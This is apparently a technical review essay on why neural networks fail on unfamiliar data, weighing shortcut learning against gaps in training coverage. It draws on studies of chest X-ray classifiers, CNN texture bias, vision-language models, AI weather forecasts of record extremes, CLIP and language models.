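| Trained on | NIH and Mount Sinai pooled | Mount Sinai only | NIH only | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.773 | 0.695 | 0.750 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.862 | 0.802 | 0.717 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.931 | 0.805 | 0.733 | 0.815 |

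Adding NIH images to the Mount Sinai training set raised the pooled AUC from 0.862 to 0.931. It barely changed the AUC on Mount Sinai images alone, and on NIH images alone the joint network did slightly worse than a network trained only on NIH images. Nearly all of the gain therefore came from ranking images from one hospital against images from the other, where the hospital cue helps.

The joint network's score fell from 0.931 on the pooled test to 0.815 in Indiana, but it did no worse there than within either of its own hospitals. The pooled test had therefore probably overstated its ability to recognise pneumonia. The comparison is rough, since the patients differed and only 39 of the Indiana images showed pneumonia.

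### COVID-19 and the markers on the film

In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) edited the suspected cues directly. They trained networks in the same way as several groups that had reported accurate detection of COVID-19 in chest X-rays. The positive images came from a collection of 408 X-rays taken from scientific publications and other online sources, and the negative images came from the NIH. Any consistent difference between the two sources, such as the lettering on the film, therefore predicted the diagnosis perfectly.

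The networks lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. DeGrave and colleagues had expected networks trained on the Spanish data to use fewer shortcuts, because the positive and negative images came from the same region, but those networks also did well on held-out images and poorly on images from elsewhere. DeGrave thought clinics were unlikely to have adopted such models widely, according to the Allen School (2021), the researchers' department at the University of Washington.

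The researchers identified the cues in three steps, starting with saliency maps, a kind of attribution method. The maps highlighted parts of the lungs, but also the left and right markers, arrows on the images and the image edges.

Next, they trained a generative network to make negative X-rays look like positive ones and vice versa. The network changed the opacity of the lungs, which is a genuine sign of the disease, but it also added or removed markers and altered the borders. From this step alone, they could tell how the two sets of images differed but not which differences the classifier used.

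Finally, they edited the X-rays by hand. Swapping the markers between a positive and a negative image raised the negative image's log odds of COVID-19 by 13.85, enough to turn a predicted probability of 0.1% into 99.9%, and lowered the positive image's by 5.63. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. The reported p-values imply that only four of these raised the negative image's output more than the marker swap did, and that none lowered the positive image's output more. Moving the patient's shoulders to the top of a negative image, where they tended to be in positive images, raised the log odds by 6.57.

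Other researchers have looked for such cues in the data sets themselves. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* used classifiers that were each built to detect one cue. It found that sharpness and contrast separated positive from negative images in COVIDx, an early public collection, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals. This method can rule out only cues for which someone has built a detector. More recently, *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* named shortcut learning as a major reason for the shortage of clinically viable models early in the pandemic and recommended checking data sets for such problems before training.

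### Texture and shape

For photographs, the main dispute concerns texture. In 2018, Geirhos and colleagues argued that convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across the whole image, are biased towards texture when trained on ImageNet. Their conflict test used style transfer to combine the shape of one class with the texture of another, such as a boat with the texture of a chair. The networks tended to classify these images by texture, while people tended to classify them by shape.

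*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) raises three objections to these images. The "texture" also included colour and fragments of contour. It covered the background as well as the object, so it took up more of the image. And people answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have steered them towards shape. More generally, the feature that determines a network's answer when features conflict may just be the more conspicuous one, and the network may rely heavily on another feature in ordinary photographs.

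Burgert and colleagues therefore suppressed one feature at a time in 800 photographs from 16 everyday classes. To disrupt global shape, they cut each image into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffled the pieces. They used a 6 × 6 grid to disrupt local shape, the contours of an object's parts. They also smoothed surfaces with a filter that mostly preserved edges, and removed colour by converting images to greyscale. Twenty people saw the same images for a fifth of a second each. The table gives accuracy as a percentage of accuracy on the original images.

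| | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| EfficientNet | 87.0 | 24.0 | 89.2 | 98.7 |
| CLIP, trained on images with text | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape, but their tests removed more of the shape than of the texture. By their measures, the filter left about 52% of the texture, while the 6 × 6 shuffle left only about 18% of the shape. A network that relied equally on both would probably lose more accuracy from the shuffle. Shuffling also creates artificial edges between the pieces, and the researchers acknowledge that such artefacts may affect the results. Still, the shuffle left texture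 almost intact, so a network that needed only texture should have kept most of its accuracy.

The two ResNet50s have the same architecture, so the difference between 27.6% and 61.8% must come from training. This counts against the strong claim, made in the position paper *CNNs Don't See Shape* (Kayyam, 2026), that purely feed-forward convolutional networks are fundamentally texture-biased and that more data or augmentation (training on altered copies of images) won't fix it. But modern training doesn't reliably fix the bias either, as EfficientNet's 24.0% shows.

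Earlier work suggests why the conflict images might have misled researchers. Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018) found that networks failed to recognize objects whose local contours had been changed, while people had no difficulty. They concluded that networks have access to local relations between edges but not to an object's global shape. If so, a network could classify a conflict image by its "texture" class because of the texture's local contours.

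Networks don't favour texture in every conflict test. *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently*, published in May 2026, tested five networks on images that combined only an object's outer contour with the texture of another class. The networks' answers matched the shape more often than the texture, in 35% of trials compared with 27%. People matched the shape in 87% of trials and the texture in 56%, but their task was different because the researchers told them which feature to use. The paper still calls the networks considerably more texture-biased than people.

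The largest comparison, an *iScience* study led by Biyu J. He of New York University, tested more than 200 networks. *200 AI Models Share One Surprising Blind Spot* (Voss, 2026) reports that the researchers altered global shape, internal parts and texture separately, and that every network did worse than people when only global shape was available. This indicates that networks get less out of global shape than people do, but it doesn't show that they prefer texture in ordinary photographs, where both cues are present. Voss is inconsistent about the cause, first denying that the problem lies in the data and later giving training on large passive data sets as the leading hypothesis.

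A network that recognises objects from small patches of contour and surface could produce all of these results, because it would be more easily swayed by texture than people are, lose most of its accuracy when local contours are broken up, and do poorly with silhouettes. Even a network that prefers shape in conflict tests may not recognise objects as wholes. Doshi, Fel and colleagues (2025) report in *Towards Holistic Vision in Deep Neural Networks* that networks with this preference still struggle to integrate parts into wholes.

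Texture and colour aren't necessarily surface cues. When Burgert and colleagues trained networks on aerial and satellite images, reducing texture substantially lowered performance, but fields and residential areas do differ in texture. Removing colour greatly lowered performance on most of their medical data sets, but colour can be a real sign of disease in images of skin and tissue. These tests measure which features a network uses, not whether those features will remain dependable.

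### Cues in vision-language models

Vision-language models answer questions about images in words. They learn from such vast collections of web data that nobody can list the possible cues in advance. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, started from mistakes instead:

1. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, answered 55,911 multiple-choice questions from existing benchmarks and got 11,225 wrong.
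2. GPT-4o then judged which mistakes might be due to a surface cue and named the likely cue. This left 1,717 questions, of which human annotators kept 194.
3. For each question, an image generator produced ten images with the cue and ten without it, all with the same correct answer. For example, an umbrella in a sunny scene might lead a model to answer that it is raining.
4. The researchers kept a question if at least one of three models was at least 30 percentage points less accurate with the cue than without it. This left 124 questions, each with a different cue.

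Fifteen models from 2025 or earlier were then tested. On the 124 original images, none got more than 37.9% right, below the 40.7% expected from guessing. The best score on the generated images with the cue was 51.5%. On ordinary questions from the same benchmarks, the models scored between 64% and 85%.

The low scores on the original images partly reflect how Yang and colleagues chose the images. They included only questions that GPT-4o had got wrong, so we can learn little from its own 15.3%, and other models may tend to make the same mistakes. The ordinary questions may be easier for reasons other than the missing cue, so they are not a matched comparison. The generated images without the cue would be one, but Yang and colleagues used them only for selection and don't report the models' accuracy on them.

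Some of the selected cues may also be false. With ten images in each group, a difference of 30 percentage points is only three images. If a model got half of each group right on average, a difference at least that large would occur by chance about 13% of the time, and in at least one of three independent models about a third of the time. Since 64% of the candidates passed, well above that rate, most of the cues are probably real. Some of the mistakes, such as taking a mannequin for a person, seem to come more from a difficult image than from a correlation.

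Warning models about misleading features helped. GPT-4o's accuracy on the original images rose from 16.1% to 41.9%, though its accuracy on ordinary questions fell by about two points. Fine-tuning, meaning further training on a smaller data set, had a larger effect. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned two open models on some of the cues and tested them on others:

| Fine-tuned on | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, new cues | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, ordinary questions | Llama-3.2-11B, new cues | Llama-3.2-11B, ordinary questions |
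|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.2% | 81.2% | 41.6% | 73.4% |
| Original images with cues | 45.6% | 81.4% | 59.2% | 66.5% |
| Generated images with cues | 78.4% | 67.2% | 80.0% | 56.8% |
| Ordinary questions | 34.4% | 79.8% | 48.8% | 71.2% |

Yang and colleagues suggest that the models learned a general skill of attending to the whole scene, and that accuracy on ordinary questions fell because the models had relied on shortcuts to answer them. Alternatively, the models could have improved by learning to reject whatever answer the most conspicuous feature suggests, since that answer is always wrong in the questions with cues. That rule would also carry over to new cues, and it would lower accuracy on ordinary questions, where the obvious answer is usually right.

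### How much of the fall the cue explains

Even when a model relies on a cue, most of its accuracy loss on new data can have other causes. Ideally, researchers would make the cue uninformative throughout the original test set and compare the resulting loss with the loss on the new data. If accuracy fell from 95% to 85% after this edit and from 95% to 70% on the new data, the cue would account for roughly 10 of the 25 points lost, provided the edit did no other damage.

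The marker swaps of DeGrave and colleagues can't be used for this comparison, because they measure changes in log odds for individual images, not a loss of accuracy over a test set. The researchers attributed the loss at new hospitals to surface cues by ruling out other explanations. Simpler networks generalised no better. The gap also remained when the researchers counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19, so a change in the meaning of the label is a less likely cause. Thin coverage could still be a cause, since the first training set had only 408 positive images.

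The fall in performance at a new hospital can also understate how much a model relies on cues. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex, and whether the X-ray beam had entered from the front or the back, at new hospitals too. If either correlates with COVID-19 at both the original and the new hospital, a model that relies on it can still perform well at the new one. They therefore warn that a good result at a new hospital does not prove that a model has learned to recognise the disease.

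Zech and colleagues came closer to the ideal comparison by changing how well the hospital predicted pneumonia in the training data. They drew five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, keeping the overall rate of pneumonia at 5% and varying only how the cases were divided between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC at these hospitals | AUC in Indiana | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
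| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 | 0.258 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 | 0.210 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 | 0.007 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 | 0.104 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 | 0.166 |

When the hospital carried no information about pneumonia, the model's AUC was almost as high in Indiana as at the original hospitals, so the cue seems to account for nearly all of the fall in the other sets. In the first set, the AUC fell by 0.258. Compared with the balanced set, the cue had raised the AUC at the original hospitals by 0.160 and lowered it in Indiana by 0.091. More than half of the fall therefore came from losing an advantage that had nothing to do with recognising pneumonia. However, the Indiana figures are imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.645 to 0.819 for the balanced set.

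Hospital identity can't explain every drop in performance in the study. The network trained only at Mount Sinai went from an AUC of 0.802 there to 0.717 at the NIH, and the one trained only at the NIH went from 0.750 to 0.695 at Mount Sinai. Each was trained on X-rays from a single hospital, so it could not have learned to use the hospital to predict pneumonia. At Mount Sinai, the department may have served as a cue. A network could tell inpatient from emergency X-rays without error, and pneumonia was more common among the inpatients (41.1% against 32.8%). But the patients at Mount Sinai were probably sicker than those at the NIH, and the software that labelled Mount Sinai's X-rays counted pneumonia even if the radiologist mentioned it only as a possibility. The study can't separate the effect of a department cue from the effects of these differences in patients and labels.

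## Inputs beyond the range or coverage of the training data

The main alternative to the surface-cue explanation is poor coverage, meaning that training did little or nothing to determine the model's output on the new input. That output depends on the model's architecture and on the function that gradient descent happened to find. If this explanation is right, errors should occur wherever the training data leave a gap, whether or not the correlations in those data still hold.

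### What networks compute far from their data

Many neural networks consist largely of rectified linear units (ReLUs). Each unit computes max(0, w·x + b) from its inputs x, so its output is either zero or linear in x. If an input keeps moving away from the origin in a fixed direction, eventually no unit switches on or off again, and the network's output then follows a straight line. In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) showed that this happens almost as soon as the input leaves the training range, where straight lines fitted to the predictions explained more than 99% of their variance. For very wide two-layer networks trained in very small steps, they also proved that the slope comes within ε of its final value at a distance of order 1/ε.

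Such a network gets most curved functions wrong outside the range of its training data. Suppose it has learned y = x² between −1 and 1 and continues past x = 1 in a straight line with the curve's slope at that point, 2. At x = 3 it outputs 5 instead of 9. Linear functions are easier, but the network still needs training inputs in every direction from the origin to extrapolate them. When Xu and colleagues held one coordinate constant in the training data, or allowed only positive values, the networks extrapolated badly. They did better when the right curve was built into the architecture. Networks with tanh units could extrapolate the tanh function, though not other functions.

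Pixel values can't grow without limit, but images can still become unfamiliar when their patterns change, as when a drawing replaces a photograph. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found that predictions on such inputs often drift towards a constant. This constant, c, is the single answer that minimises the average training loss, (1/N) Σ ℓ(c, yᵢ), for a network that ignores its input. For a classifier with the usual cross-entropy loss, c is the list of class frequencies in the training set, and for squared error it is the average label. To measure how unfamiliar each test set was, the researchers trained a domain classifier to tell test inputs from training inputs. The better this classifier did, the closer the predictions were to c, and this trend appeared in eight data sets of images and text.

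Kang and colleagues trace the drift to the weights of the trained network, which respond mainly to the few directions in which training inputs vary. An unfamiliar input has a smaller component in those directions, so its signal shrinks from layer to layer. The output then depends largely on the biases, the constants that each layer adds, and the biases alone produce an output close to the best constant. Exceptions include adversarial inputs, which are deliberately altered to mislead the network. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't yet predict when the drift will occur.

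These results are compatible. In a ReLU network without biases, doubling an input doubles the output, so the output is linear along every direction from the origin. But the slope is close to zero in directions that the weights barely respond to. The output is more likely to grow linearly when a familiar quantity takes an extreme value, and to drift to a constant when a high-dimensional input has an unfamiliar pattern.

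The drift can be useful. Kang and colleagues trained networks to predict the reward for each of ten possible answers (+1 if right, −4 if wrong) and for abstaining (always 0). A network that ignores the image should predict a reward of 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 4 = −3.5 for each answer, so it should abstain. The networks did abstain more often as the images got noisier, while ordinary classifiers almost never abstained.

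### Records in the weather

Weather forecasting is a convenient test of the coverage explanation because values outside the training range are easy to find. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) compares three AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, with HRES, the high-resolution physics-based model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). All three AI models learned from the 1979 to 2017 portion of ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather on a global grid. The version of GraphCast that produced the 2020 forecasts also learned from 2018 and 2019.

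A 2020 value counted as a record if it was above the highest or below the lowest value for the same grid cell and calendar month in 1979–2017. Over land outside Antarctica, there were 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records.

Averaged over all weather, GraphCast and FuXi forecast temperature better than HRES at most lead times (the intervals between a forecast and the weather it describes), and all three AI models forecast wind better. For record-breaking events, though, HRES had smaller errors at almost all lead times. The AI models predicted too few records and underestimated how extreme they were. Their errors grew almost linearly with the margin by which an event broke the previous record, as though a soft cap held the forecasts near the local training extreme. The pattern recurred in 2018 and in regions where heat records have different physical causes. Zhang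 and colleagues conclude that the AI models have a structural problem with extrapolation. They argue that physics-based models avoid it because physical laws hold beyond the range of past observations.

Machine-learning weather models can sometimes forecast events more extreme than any in their training data for a region. *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (2026) reports that GraphCast and AIFS, ECMWF's AI model, forecast the 2024 rainfall in Dubai up to eight days ahead, although it was roughly twice the maximum in the region's training data. The proposed explanation, called "translocation", is that a global model can learn from similar events in other regions.

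A local record need not lie beyond the training data as a whole. The United Kingdom first reached 40 °C in July 2022, but a model trained on data from Spain would already have had temperatures that high in its training set. Treating every out-of-range value as out-of-distribution also classifies too much weather as unfamiliar. The heat records of 2020 were spread over 732 twice-daily weather maps, an average of about 220 record-setting land cells per map, and the AI models scored well on average on those same maps.

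### How selection can imitate a cap

A test that includes only cases where a record was broken favours a model that predicts records too often, because its false alarms are left out. This problem is known as the forecaster's dilemma. To address it, Zhang and colleagues also selected cases by the forecasts, keeping those in which both HRES and an operational version of GraphCast predicted a record. HRES still did better, as it did on precision-recall curves, which take false alarms into account.

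This check doesn't explain why the errors grew with the margin of the record. A model that minimises squared error learns to forecast the average of all the weather that could follow. Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, point out that even a perfect forecast of this average is too low, on average, in the cases that turn out extreme. Suppose tomorrow's temperature is normally distributed with a mean of 39 °C and a standard deviation of 1 °C, and the record is 40 °C. The ideal forecast is 39 °C, which is more than 1 °C too low whenever the record is broken.

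- Outcomes above 40 °C average 40.5 °C, so the forecast is 1.5 degrees too low.
- Outcomes above 41 °C average 41.4 °C, so it is 2.4 degrees too low.
- Outcomes above 42 °C average 42.3 °C, so it is 3.3 degrees too low.

The error grows almost linearly with the margin, although this forecaster knows the true distribution and has no difficulty extrapolating.

HRES is a single simulation rather than an average, so this effect pulls it less towards the middle. The same difference appears among physics-based forecasts. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compared HRES with the mean of ECMWF's ensemble, a set of runs of the same physics-based system from slightly different starting conditions. On the heat records of 2022, the ensemble mean had much larger errors than HRES. Neither forecast comes from a trained network,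 so missing training data can't explain the gap, though the finer resolution of HRES may explain part of it.

The ranking also depends on which data count as the truth. Following standard practice, Zhang and colleagues measured the errors of the ERA5-trained models against ERA5, and those of HRES against the analysis from which HRES starts its own forecasts. Van Velthoven and colleagues repeated the comparison on a coarser grid, measuring every model against both references. These are the typical (root-mean-square) errors of two-day temperature forecasts in 2020, in degrees Celsius, with ERA5 defining the heat records:

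| | All cases, against ERA5 | All cases, against HRES analysis | Heat records, against ERA5 | Heat records, against HRES analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 1.60 | 0.96 | 2.27 | 0.87 |
| GraphCast | 0.98 | 1.36 | 1.42 | 1.40 |
| Pangu-Weather | 1.08 | 1.33 | 1.48 | 1.42 |
| FuXi | 1.02 | 1.41 | 1.42 | 1.49 |

HRES and the machine-learning models each have the smaller error when forecasts are scored against their own reference data, on record days as on ordinary ones. Against its own analysis, HRES even has a smaller error on the records than on average. This is less surprising given that only a third of the heat records in ERA5 were also records in the HRES analysis. Zhang and colleagues also tested the models with the HRES analysis as the common reference, and HRES again did better. That test is fairer to GraphCast, whose operational version had been trained further on HRES analyses,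 than to Pangu-Weather, which had not.

The evidence of a deficit is stronger for wind. On observed wind records, HRES had the smallest errors whichever reference Van Velthoven and colleagues used. But averaging over possible futures also flattens peaks in wind, so this result doesn't establish that sparse training data is the cause.

### AI ensembles and the records of 2022

*Traditional models still 'outperform AI' for extreme weather forecasts* (Tandon, 2026) quotes Leonardo Olivetti, who works on AI forecasting, calling the three AI models an "older generation". Newer models produce ensembles, so they can assign a substantial probability to a record-breaking value even if their average forecast is below it. Zhang and colleagues expected these newer models to face similar problems because they learn from the same historical data.

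Newer models have done better so far. Wessel and colleagues tested two AI ensembles, WeatherGen and WeatherNext 2, on the heat records of 2022. Depending on lead time, 39–45% of the records were hotter than every member of the physics-based ensemble had forecast, compared with 11–21% for WeatherGen and 9–17% for WeatherNext 2. A simple statistical correction reduced the physics-based ensemble's figure to 9–16%, so many of its misses came from correctable errors in its average and spread. The AI ensembles were still better than the corrected physics-based ensemble at predicting whether a record would occur.

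These figures use the HRES analysis as the truth, and the results were mixed when ERA5 was used instead. Against measurements from 5,778 weather stations, the AI ensembles again scored better at predicting records, by 7% and 10% three days ahead.

Van Velthoven and colleagues found similar advantages for heat and cold in four AI ensembles, but not consistently for wind. Measured against ERA5, the advantage for heat grew as they raised the threshold further beyond the record. At the highest threshold they compared in detail, however, such heat occurred in only 28 cases, each a single grid cell at one time, and most of the AI ensembles' advantage came from fewer false alarms. The physics-based ensemble had predicted such heat about eight times too often. In those 28 cases, three of the four AI ensembles did worse than the physics-based one.

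Bias in the training data may also explain why some forecasts of tropical cyclones are too weak. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) found that FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2, located about 90% of 41 storms better than the physics-based ensemble but tended to underestimate their peak winds. ERA5, on which the model was trained, also underestimates cyclone winds, so the model may have learned this bias rather than failed to extrapolate.

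Wessel and colleagues caution that their results do not rule out limits on extrapolation, and *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026) still lists underperformance on unprecedented extremes as a fundamental limitation. Zhang and colleagues' comparison alone is weak evidence for this limitation, particularly for temperature.

### Are local norms a surface cue?

If forecasts do lean towards what is normal for a place, the model may be using a shortcut. Place and month can count as surface cues because they predict temperature well in training, but less well during a record heatwave or in a warmer climate. However, a good forecaster should also lean towards the usual temperature when the outcome is uncertain. This becomes a shortcut if the model does it even when the current state of the atmosphere already indicates a different temperature.

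One way to test whether a weather model relies on local norms would be to keep the atmospheric state the same and change only the inputs that identify the place. Latitude and terrain also affect the weather physically, so a physics-based model would have to provide the correct forecast for comparison. *Harnessing AI data-driven global weather models for climate attribution* (2024) did the reverse for an extreme 2017 storm over California, keeping the place the same and using past and future versions of the climate. In the harder case, two of the AI models had lost almost all of the climate signal after 24 hours. This is consistent with reliance on local norms, but a general failure on unfamiliar states would produce the same result.

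Removing training examples separates the explanations better. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (2025), Sun and colleagues retrained an AI weather model, FourCastNet, without strong tropical cyclones (categories 3 to 5), then tested it on storms of category 5, the strongest. When they removed the strong storms worldwide, the model could not forecast category 5 storms accurately, although its general forecasts were about as good as before. When they removed them from only one ocean basin, training on strong storms elsewhere still gave the model some skill on the strongest storms in that basin. A model that relied on the basin's norms should have failed, so this result, like the Dubai forecast, favours the coverage explanation.

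### Drawings in web-scale training data

It is harder to say what lies outside the training data of image-text models, because their data come from all over the web. CLIP, for example, learns to match images with captions and classifies a picture by comparing it with captions such as "a photo of a dog". It loses much less accuracy on drawings than classifiers trained on ImageNet do, possibly because its training data included many drawings.

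In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) asked whether CLIP generalizes well because its training data contains near copies of the test images. They removed the training images most similar to the test images until the rest were no more similar to the test images than ImageNet's training images are. CLIP models trained on the reduced data did worse on some test sets, but their accuracy stayed high overall.

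In *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024), Mayilvahanan and colleagues went further and removed a whole style from the training data. They built one large training set of only natural images and another of renditions, such as drawings and paintings. They trained CLIP models on these sets and found that much of CLIP's performance on renditions depends on having renditions in the training data. They conclude that web-scale data create an illusion of out-of-distribution generalisation. Together, the experiments suggest that CLIP needs examples of the style but not close matches to the test images.

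This is good evidence that coverage matters, though it doesn't rule out a role for surface cues. Fur helps to identify a dog in a photograph, but a line drawing has no fur texture. Adding drawings to the training set therefore both covers the new inputs and penalises a rule that depends on texture. One way to separate these effects would be to reduce the texture in ordinary photographs, as Burgert and colleagues did, and compare models trained with and without drawings. Both models would have been trained on many photographs, so if the one trained with drawings classified the altered photographs more accurately, the drawings probably changed which features it uses.

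### Rare concepts

Coverage is also a matter of degree. Udandarao and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, counted how often the concepts in standard tests appeared in five collections of training images and captions, then compared the counts with the accuracy of 34 models. The relation was roughly

accuracy ≈ a + b · log₁₀(number of training examples of the concept).

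Each tenfold increase in examples goes with about the same gain, so going from 1,000 pictures of a concept to 10,000 helps about as much as going from 100,000 to a million. The trend remained when the researchers controlled for similarity between training and test images, and when they used synthetic data.

The correlation between rarity and errors doesn't prove that rarity causes the errors. Rare concepts may also be harder, if they include more species or aircraft types that are easy to confuse. A rare class contains few exceptions to a surface cue, so a model has few chances to learn to stop relying on that cue.

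### When an out-of-distribution test is only interpolation

Leaving a human-defined category out of the training data may not force a model to extrapolate much, because the remaining data can still cover the features the model uses. In *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials* (2024), Li and colleagues ran more than 700 tests on materials whose chemistry or structural symmetry was absent from the training set. Models, including simple ones based on decision trees, did well on most of the tests. When the researchers mapped the materials by the features the models used, the test materials in most tasks lay in regions that the training data covered well. In the tasks where models did badly, most test materials lay outside those regions, and larger training sets or longer training helped little or even made results worse.

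Under a strict geometric definition, a model interpolates when an input lies inside the convex hull of its training data, which is the set of all weighted averages of the data points, and extrapolates when the input lies outside it. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) argue in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* that, by this definition, interpolation almost never happens in data with more than about 100 dimensions.

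In high dimensions, a new input can fall outside the convex hull of the training data (the set of all weighted averages of the training inputs) even when it comes from the same distribution. Suppose each input has 100 independent coordinates, each following a standard normal distribution. A new input then lies about √100 = 10 from the origin. Along the direction of that input, the training inputs also follow a standard normal distribution, so even the furthest of a million reaches only about 5. No weighted average can reach further than the furthest point, so the new input is outside the hull. Getting it inside would take at least about e^(d/2) training examples in d dimensions, or 5 × 10²¹ for d = 100. Models often do well on such inputs, so being outside the hull can't by itself explain a failure.

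Zhang and colleagues mention this argument, but they use the range of each variable instead because convex hulls take too much computation in high dimensions. Any point outside a variable's range is also outside the hull, but a point can lie within every range and still be a combination that training never included. Xu and colleagues describe surface cues in these terms, using the example of training pictures in which camels appear only in deserts. If the first coordinate is 1 for a camel and 0 for a cow, and the second is 1 for desert and 0 for grass, the training pictures occupy only the points (1, 1) and (0, 0). A camel on grass is (1, 0), which is within both ranges but outside the hull.

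If the training data lacks camels on grass, the coverage and surface-cue explanations describe the same gap, and only the model's response to such an image can distinguish them. If the model falls back on class frequencies, as Kang and colleagues' work would suggest, its prediction should be uncertain between "camel" and "cow". If it relies on the background, it should confidently answer "cow" and switch to "camel" when the grass is replaced with sand. Confidence alone doesn't establish a shortcut, because a network can be confidently wrong about an unfamiliar input for other reasons. Answers that keep following the background across many different animals are stronger evidence.

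## Language models on reworded and unfamiliar problems

Companies rarely publish the text they use to train language models, so for most models, outsiders can't search it for a given problem as they could search an available set of training photographs for a camel on grass. This makes it hard to know which problems are new to a model, and therefore whether it failed because it relied on a surface cue or because its training text didn't cover that kind of problem.

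### What counts as out-of-distribution for a model trained on the web

Developers first train a language model to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous collection of text, a stage called pretraining. They then train it further on instructions and good answers. Even someone with a complete copy of the training text couldn't use it to settle whether a given question is out-of-distribution, because almost any question of a few sentences is a new string of words, although its vocabulary, grammar and subject are familiar.

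It can be hard to say whether a reworded problem is out-of-distribution, because that depends on whether one looks at the whole text or at its parts. *The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) uses a riddle that illustrates this. A cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday, which is possible because his horse is called Sunday. If he rides out on Monday instead, there is no trick, and the answer is just that Monday comes after Sunday. The altered text may not exist anywhere on the web, but riddles and days of the week are very common there.

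Test questions may also be in the training text, so a high score may partly reflect memory. To check, Fascendini and colleagues gave each model the first 40% of a riddle's words and asked it to continue word for word. They chose 40% after finding that 20% was often too little to identify the riddle, while 60% left mostly stock phrases such as "How is that possible?" for the model to supply. Nine models completed one well-known riddle about an echo almost perfectly. Such a completion is strong evidence that the riddle was in the training text, but a failure is only weak evidence that it wasn't. Qwen3.5, for example, reproduced only one riddle in 30 nearly verbatim but closely paraphrased many others.

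Researchers have to estimate a problem's rarity indirectly. Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, measured how common the three-word sequences in their questions were. They also used GPT-2, an older model, to measure surprisal, which is −log p for a word to which the model assigns probability p. Both measures describe the wording, which can be common or strange regardless of how rare the problem is. With image-text models, researchers could at least count how often a concept appeared in public training collections.

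Researchers can instead control some of the training. They can train a small model from scratch on artificial data, so that they know exactly what is new to it. They can also fine-tune a large model, but then they know only what was in the fine-tuning data.

### Sentence patterns tied to a subject

In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned large models to test whether the models would learn to associate a question's grammatical pattern with its subject area. Their standard example is "Where is Paris located?", which has the pattern adverb, verb, proper noun, verb. If most questions with this pattern are about geography, a model could use the pattern as a cue to answer with a country. The researchers report that a model still answered "France" to the meaningless question "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", which has a similar pattern.

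For the main experiment, the researchers took facts about places, people, organisations and creative works from a database derived from Wikipedia. Each fact links a subject to an object by a relation, such as the country a place is in or the genre of a work. They gave each relation its own grammatical pattern. For countries, for example, the subject "is generally understood to have a fundamental association with" the object. They kept the wording vague so that no single word would reveal the subject area. They then used 21,606 such examples to fine-tune three sizes of OLMo 2, a family of open models pretrained on 3 trillion tokens.

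In the test, a model had to supply the object. The prompts used the wording from training, synonyms, antonyms, random words that kept the parts of speech ("nonsense"), or a paraphrase with a different grammatical pattern. Each kind of prompt came in two versions, one with the pattern that belonged to the relation and one with a pattern from another subject area. These are the percentages of expected answers from the versions of OLMo 2 that had already been through instruction training:

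| Model size and pattern | Training wording | Synonyms | Antonyms | Nonsense | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters, own pattern | 93 | 91 | 90 | 24 | 53 |
| 1 billion, other subject's pattern | 42 | 40 | 41 | 25 | 44 |
| 7 billion, own pattern | 92 | 91 | 90 | 22 | 75 |
| 7 billion, other subject's pattern | 51 | 43 | 49 | 27 | 63 |
| 13 billion, own pattern | 94 | 93 | 93 | 13 | 84 |
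| 13 billion, other subject's pattern | 40 | 42 | 56 | 24 | 50 |

Borrowing a pattern from another subject area lowered scores by 37 to 54 points, whether the models saw the training wording, synonyms or antonyms. The largest model was no more robust than the smallest. The models also gave the expected answer about as often when antonyms reversed the meaning of the sentence as when synonyms preserved it. A model that had only memorised that Paris goes with France should have answered correctly whatever the pattern, so memory of the facts alone doesn't explain the results.

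The question about a clouded Paris is not typical, as the nonsense column shows. When random words filled the right pattern, these models gave the expected answer only 13–24% of the time, no more often than with the wrong pattern. The grammatical pattern was therefore not enough by itself, and the models seem to have relied on some combination of the pattern and particular words.

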